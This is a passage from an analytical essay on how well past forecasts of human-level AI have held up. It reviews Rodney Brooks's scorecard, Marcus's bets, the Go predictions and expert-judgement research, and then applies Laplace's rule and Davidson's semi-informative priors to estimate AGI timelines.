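The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the fullest record of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space flight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he named a year before which something would not happen. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic". That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settled several of them early because he saw no chance of a surprise in the time left.

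| Predicted in 2018 | Brooks's date | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts language models in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in general use | 2025 | Too early, by his own account |
| A laboratory robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | Not before 2025 | Held |
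| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks, such as washing | Not before 2028 | Settled early as held |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Settled early as held |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in one major US city | Not before 2032 | Open according to Brooks, but arguably false |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

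His predictions about robots have held up well. Many readers in 2018 thought he was too pessimistic, but most of the technology has turned out to be even further away than he said. He reports that no laboratory has shown a robot that can reliably get an old person out of bed, and that humanoid robots still can't find their way around an unfamiliar, cluttered home.

Two of the entries should be judged more strictly. Language models are an application of deep learning, so counting them as its successor is generous. Brooks also expected the popular press to be writing by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, and it plainly was not.

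Whether the taxi prediction has held depends on what "driverless" means. Passengers in San Francisco can already take a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel between places they choose. Brooks doesn't accept this as driverless, because Waymo's staff can send the cars instructions remotely and gig workers come out to close doors that passengers have left open. That is a fair point about the technology, but he relaxed the rule for the 50-city prediction, which he was going to win under either rule. By the relaxed rule, the prediction about one city failed in June 2024, when Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone, about seven and a half years before 2032.

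Nothing on the list is about programming, mathematics or written work, so someone could agree with everything Brooks says about robots and still expect AI to do most office work by 2030.

### Marcus, the Go players and Karpathy

Gary Marcus's short-term predictions have mostly held. He said no single system would complete more than four of the ten tasks he and Miles Brundage drew up by the end of 2025. jessicata marks this correct and thinks AI could perhaps do one of them, reading comprehension, although a reader argued that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably also write the required 10,000-line program. For 2026, Marcus predicted that domestic humanoid robots would be "all demo and very little product", which fits what Brooks describes.

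Marcus and Brundage have bet on the tasks. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needed to be about 91 per cent sure of winning to expect to break even, while Marcus needed only to think he had a better than 9 per cent chance. If Marcus wins, the result will count heavily against Brundage's confidence but won't show that Marcus was right to be confident.

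Marcus did worst on mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, thought it likely that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge within a year. Todd recalls that Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Schmidt's deadline passed a few months before the Riemann announcement. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed independent technical checks on the proof by 27 November and that all the main ones succeeded, though the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not yet accepted it. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), people still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. So Schmidt's date was slightly early and he perhaps overestimated the machines, but he was much closer than Marcus.

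Another sceptical bet on mathematics looks at risk. In 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt gave Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, odds of three to one against AI being able to write number-theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* within five years, at $100,000 or less per paper. The bet is still open, and Litt could still win if AI can write such papers but only at a higher price.

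People had earlier made the same mistake about Go. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, *The New York Times* quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut as saying that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 19 years later. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* in 2014 that it would take "maybe ten years". AlphaGo beat a professional the following year. Hut's reasoning was sound for programs that only search through moves, because Go has too many. It failed because DeepMind combined search with networks that had learned to judge positions.

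Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. Newspapers treated him as a sceptic, and his date of roughly 2035 can't be judged yet. But his estimate was much shorter than the 18 years AI researchers had given for HLMI in AI Impacts' survey ten months earlier.

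## Do past failures give reason to distrust today's dates?

Every predicted date for human-level AI that has already passed was wrong, or at best arguably right. This record shows that people are bad at predicting the date, but it is much weaker evidence that human-level AI is further away than forecasters now think.

### Why experts find it hard

Armstrong and Sotala used research by James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein to make a table of the conditions under which experts judge well and badly. They thought that predicting the date of human-level AI clearly met only one of the conditions for good judgement, that people expect and allow some errors. The table below applies the most relevant conditions to forecasts made in 2026.

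| Experts judge well when | Dating human-level AI |
|---|---|
| They soon learn whether they were right | The answer usually comes decades later, if at all |
| They do the same task many times | The event happens once |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about definitions and about what test scores mean |
| They can break the problem into parts | Some modellers do, but many people just name a year |
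| They can analyse the problem objectively | Only parts of it, such as the growth of computing power |
| People expect some errors | Yes |

Feedback is one of the most important conditions for good expert judgment. Experts do best when they find out immediately whether a guess was right, and far worse when they find out late or never. Forecasting next year's test scores gives people some practice, and Steinhardt improved after one bad round. But Sarma and colleagues warn that accuracy on short, well-defined questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on long, vague ones. They add that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting and superforecasters lack knowledge of the technology, and nobody has evidence on whether the skill or the knowledge matters more here.

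Disagreement among experts is another bad sign. If people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, their training can't be what makes some of them right. Sarma and colleagues report that even people in the same organisation who look at the same data often differ widely about when AGI will arrive. In a 2025 survey, one quarter of experts thought it 81 per cent likely that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter thought it only 30 per cent likely. Within about a year, people claimed to have used AI to solve two of the problems, and if either claim counts, the event came at the very start of the fifteen-year window.

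### Steady work and new ideas

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which takes lots of hard work and money, and "insight", which takes an unexpected new idea. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take. Video games often come out late, but rarely absurdly late, and managers estimate the length of projects quite well when they aren't doing the work themselves. Moore's law may be the best example, since the efforts of many engineers averaged out to a steady trend.

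The timing of an insight is much harder to predict. Their example in 2012 was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, and the age of this one suggested that a solution wasn't close. If the proof announced in November 2026 is correct, the solution took another 14 years.

Forecasts based on computing power are valid only if human-level AI can be reached without new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often did not argue for this assumption. They thought it was best supported for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer, but the leading AI systems were developed differently.

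The grind view has since become more plausible, because networks have improved fairly predictably as they were made larger and trained with more computation and data. But researchers still disagree about whether this will be enough, a dispute that Sarma and colleagues call arguably the central one in the field. The most pessimistic view is that today's systems can't reach AGI or invent the designs that would. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. The case for grind will be much stronger if the resulting models can handle unfamiliar tasks and long chains of reasoning. If they improve only on familiar kinds of test, the date can't be predicted from trends in computation.

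A trend also lasts only as long as its causes do. World population followed von Foerster's curve until families became smaller. Language models have depended on a growing supply of text, and Sarma and colleagues cite one estimate that the good public text written by people will run out between 2026 and 2032. Developers may be able to use model-generated text instead, but nobody is sure how well that will work.

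A forecast can affect when the predicted event happens. Gordon Moore said his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chipmakers knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. Predictions that AGI will arrive soon may likewise bring it closer by attracting money and talent, or delay it by alarming governments.

Moore's law would probably have survived small changes in history, but Armstrong and Sotala found that Hanson's sequence of growth modes might not have. If, for instance, the industrial revolution depended on Protestantism, and Protestantism was a fluke, then the revolution's date was partly luck and nobody could use it to calculate when the next one is due.

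### What is known about long-range forecasts

It would help to know how well people forecast other things ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had checked large collections of such forecasts, and commissioned a new study, but found it difficult to learn much from any of them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It isn't clear whether a machine that could only do well on IQ tests, or only play chess, would count. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is much easier to judge. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was 4 per cent too high.

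Precise forecasts can be hard to assess too. Sometimes nobody collected the figures needed to check them. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and being right half the time reflects worse on someone who was 90 per cent sure than on someone who was 50 per cent sure. There was also usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with, so a forecaster could look good by sticking to easy questions. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who ran or paid for even the best-known long-range studies never checked the results, which gave the forecasters little reason to be careful.

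The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research comes closest to avoiding these problems, but most of it covers shorter periods. Most forecasts in his tournaments of the 2010s were for one to six months ahead. In an earlier project, he asked experts about politics and economics up to 25 years ahead, but when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year questions had come due. People often cite that project as showing that expert accuracy falls to the level of chance after five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy did fall towards chance, but by less than the claim had led him to expect.

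Tetlock and colleagues published more of the long-range results in 2023. The questions include whether a country will spend a larger share of its budget on defence, or deploy a nuclear weapon. Countries have done both before, so a forecaster can start from how often they happen, which isn't possible for human-level AI because nobody has built it.

### Gaps in today's methods

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, published in April 2026, found that AGI forecasting lacks most of what makes other forecasting reliable. No forecast of AGI has been settled, so nobody has a track record. The influential models come from single teams or individuals, and no one has systematically tried to reproduce them or check them for errors. In climate research and economics, competing groups have spent decades testing one another's models.

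This description is fair, though slightly too harsh on Cotra's model. Hadshar's rerun with the superforecasters' numbers and Crox's report card both partially tested the model, and the report card found a serious error. Neither tested whether the model's structure was right.

The review rates trends in computation and investment as highly robust evidence, the relationship between computation and performance as moderately robust, and specific dates as weak. It also gives its top rating to the general move towards earlier dates, because surveys, forecasting sites and models have all moved in that direction. This seems generous, since the ratings are supposed to reflect how independent the evidence is, and the review says that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. If Metaculus users read the surveys and the modellers read Metaculus,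 the agreement between the three sources may add little to the evidence from any one of them.

The review also repeats the 2012 claim that experts' dates look just like everyone else's. Armstrong and Sotala have long accepted that this claim was an error.

### The argument from past failures

All this explains why dates for human-level AI are likely to be inaccurate, but not whether they are likely to be too early. The argument that they are too early goes roughly as follows:

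1. Earlier forecasters confidently gave dates for human-level AI, and those dates failed.
2. Today's forecasters reach their dates in similar ways.
3. Today's dates will therefore probably fail too.

By 2016, Muehlhauser had come across the argument that the AI field had repeatedly exaggerated its prospects, so its current projections were probably too optimistic.

The first premise is true, but it supports less than it seems to. Simon's date of 1980 was wrong whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or in 2300, so his failure can't help anyone decide between those two dates once they know that it hasn't arrived yet. The failure does show that Simon was too confident.

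For the same reason, the argument looks just as strong immediately before the predicted event happens. In 1996, the year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a sceptic could have pointed out that Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion had passed 29 years earlier and that programmers were still promising success.

The past failures also look more like one large mistake by a small community than a long series of separate mistakes. Only 15 predictions in the 2012 collection had dates that had already passed, and hype about human-level AI had just one clear peak, before 1973.

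Forecasters were too optimistic about AI in the 1960s, but since 2021 they have mostly underestimated how well it would do on language and mathematics tests. Today's dates could therefore be too late as well as too early. Neither pattern is enough to decide which, since doing well on a test is much easier than doing all human work.

The second premise is true of only some forecasters. Simon and Minsky relied on judgement, and so do most company heads, who have a similar interest in making their field sound promising. Modellers such as Cotra measure trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, and attach probabilities to their dates. But they still have to judge how much computation human-level AI needs, or how long a task it must be able to complete. That judgement is as hard to check as Moravec's was. Dreyfus's warning about the "first-step fallacy" also applies, because a model that does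 well on short, tidy tasks may still be far from doing messy ones.

So the argument is a good reason to distrust people who predict an early date with great confidence. We need to calculate how much the long wait itself should lower our expectations.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula for this kind of problem in the 18th century. Suppose that each year of research has the same unknown chance, p, of producing human-level AI, and that before research began every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which averages 1 ÷ (n + 1) over all values of p. It follows that after n years of failure, the chance of success at some point in the next m years is

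m ÷ (n + m + 1)

AI research began in 1956. If the target is a machine that can do everything people can, the research will have failed for 70 years by the end of 2026. The chance of success is then 1 in 72 for 2027, 4 in 75 (about 5 per cent) by the end of 2030, and 24 in 95 (about 25 per cent) by the end of 2050.

The chance reaches 50 per cent when m is n + 1, so the median date is always about as far ahead as the field is old. The rule gave 1977 at the end of 1966 and 2017 at the end of 1986, and it now gives 2097. Someone who followed it would have moved the date two years later every year.

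The rule can be checked against the Riemann hypothesis. By 2012, mathematicians had failed to prove it for 153 years. The rule gave them a 14 in 168 chance, or about 8 per cent, of proving it by 2026, so a proof by then was unlikely but not extraordinary.

Laplace illustrated his formula with the sunrise. He believed that the sun had risen on each of 1,826,213 days, which made the chance of its not rising the next day 1 in 1,826,215. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), many critics called this absurd and ignored his explanation. He had said that the answer is meant for someone who knows only how often the sun has risen, and that anyone who understands why it rises can make a far better estimate.

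Another paper, *A Natural Law of Succession*, reports that critics have faulted the rule for giving both too much and too little probability to things that have never happened before. For AI, it clearly gives too much. The rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, but hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that fast.

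### Davidson's version

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but replaces its initial assumption. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and knows only how much research and computation went into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI. He then asks what that person should believe. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

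The most important number is the chance of success in the first year of research. Davidson estimated it from comparable achievements. For example, he listed 11 ambitious goals that had taken scientists and engineers a median of 75 years to reach. He also considered how often a technology transforms work and how long mathematicians take to settle well-known conjectures. He thought all of these comparisons were weak, and chose a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure.

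If the first-year chance is 1 in K, the formula becomes

m ÷ (K + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where K is 2. The table applies the formula at the end of 2026.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in 2027, after 70 failures | Chance by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 2% |

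With Davidson's central figure, 70 years of failure reduce the yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, or by about a fifth. If you expected something to take centuries, you learn little when it doesn't happen in the first few decades. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who puts the chance of that below about 5 per cent must be relying mainly on the belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

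The starting date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule and very little under Davidson's. He considered 1800, for the industrial revolution, and 2000, when he thought computers as powerful as the brain became affordable. These are the chances by the end of 2050:

| Counting from | Laplace's rule | First-year chance of 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 10% | 4% |
| 1956 | 25% | 6% |
| 2000 | 47% | 7% |

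Years are also a poor measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1 per cent increase in the total AI research done to date as one attempt. He estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11 per cent a year, compared with about 4 per cent for American research in general, so attempts were coming unusually fast. He then did the same for each 1 per cent increase in the computation used in the largest training run.

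| What counts as an attempt | Low estimate for AGI by 2036 | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Computation gives the highest central figure because so much of its growth was still to come. On Davidson's assumptions, the largest training run grew by nearly 18 powers of ten between 1956 and 2020, and would grow by another three to six by 2036. His cautious case assumed that the largest run of 2036 would cost only $100 million. If Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025 was about right, developers passed $100 million more than a decade before 2036.

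Davidson combined the three methods, assumed an initial 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, and put the probability of AGI at 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 per cent by 2036 and 5 to 35 per cent by 2100. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), his central forecast reaches 10 per cent in about 2044 and doesn't reach 50 per cent until after 2100.

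A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, called the method useless because AI research had no clear "first trial" and, even if it did, the chance of success in one trial would be no guide to the chance in later ones. Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of identical attempts. He compared his method with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those models gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of his, because someone cut off from news of the research can't rule out that only one step remains.

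A more serious limitation is that the method ignores everything AI can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. After five more years of progress, it probably makes them too low. Suppose this progress was ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2050 as if it won't. The 6 per cent in the first table would then become 39 per cent. The estimate therefore depends far more on the weight given to recent progress than on the number of years of failure before it.

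### Later dates or wider ranges?

People draw two practical conclusions from the failed forecasts. The first is to move early dates later, as Lifland did for a time to correct for bias among people who work on AI safety. This has some merit, since optimists are overrepresented among people who publish dates. It makes most sense for someone like Musk, who keeps pushing his own date back.

But nobody knows how large the correction should be. A forecaster who corrected for the optimism of the 1960s would have predicted AI's 2022 results on mathematics tests less accurately, and Lifland soon moved his own date earlier again. Many of today's forecasters also know the history and may have already allowed for it, in which case correcting their dates again would count the same evidence twice.

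The other conclusion is to be less certain in both directions. Armstrong and Sotala wrote in 2012 that there were strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any date for AI. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues similarly advised governments to treat specific years as tentative and prepare for a range of possibilities. This conclusion follows more directly from the evidence, since poor feedback and unpredictable insights can make a date too late as easily as too early.

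A very wide range of dates can still help people make decisions, despite the usual complaint that it can't. A planner can act on a 10 per cent chance of AGI within a few years, just as governments plan for wars they think unlikely. A better objection is that widening the range affects early and late forecasts differently. Someone who expects human-level AI between 2028 and 2035 has almost no room to add earlier years, so greater uncertainty mostly means adding later ones. Someone who is sure it will come between 2060 and 2080 has more than thirty years to add before 2060, and should take its arrival in the 2030s more seriously.
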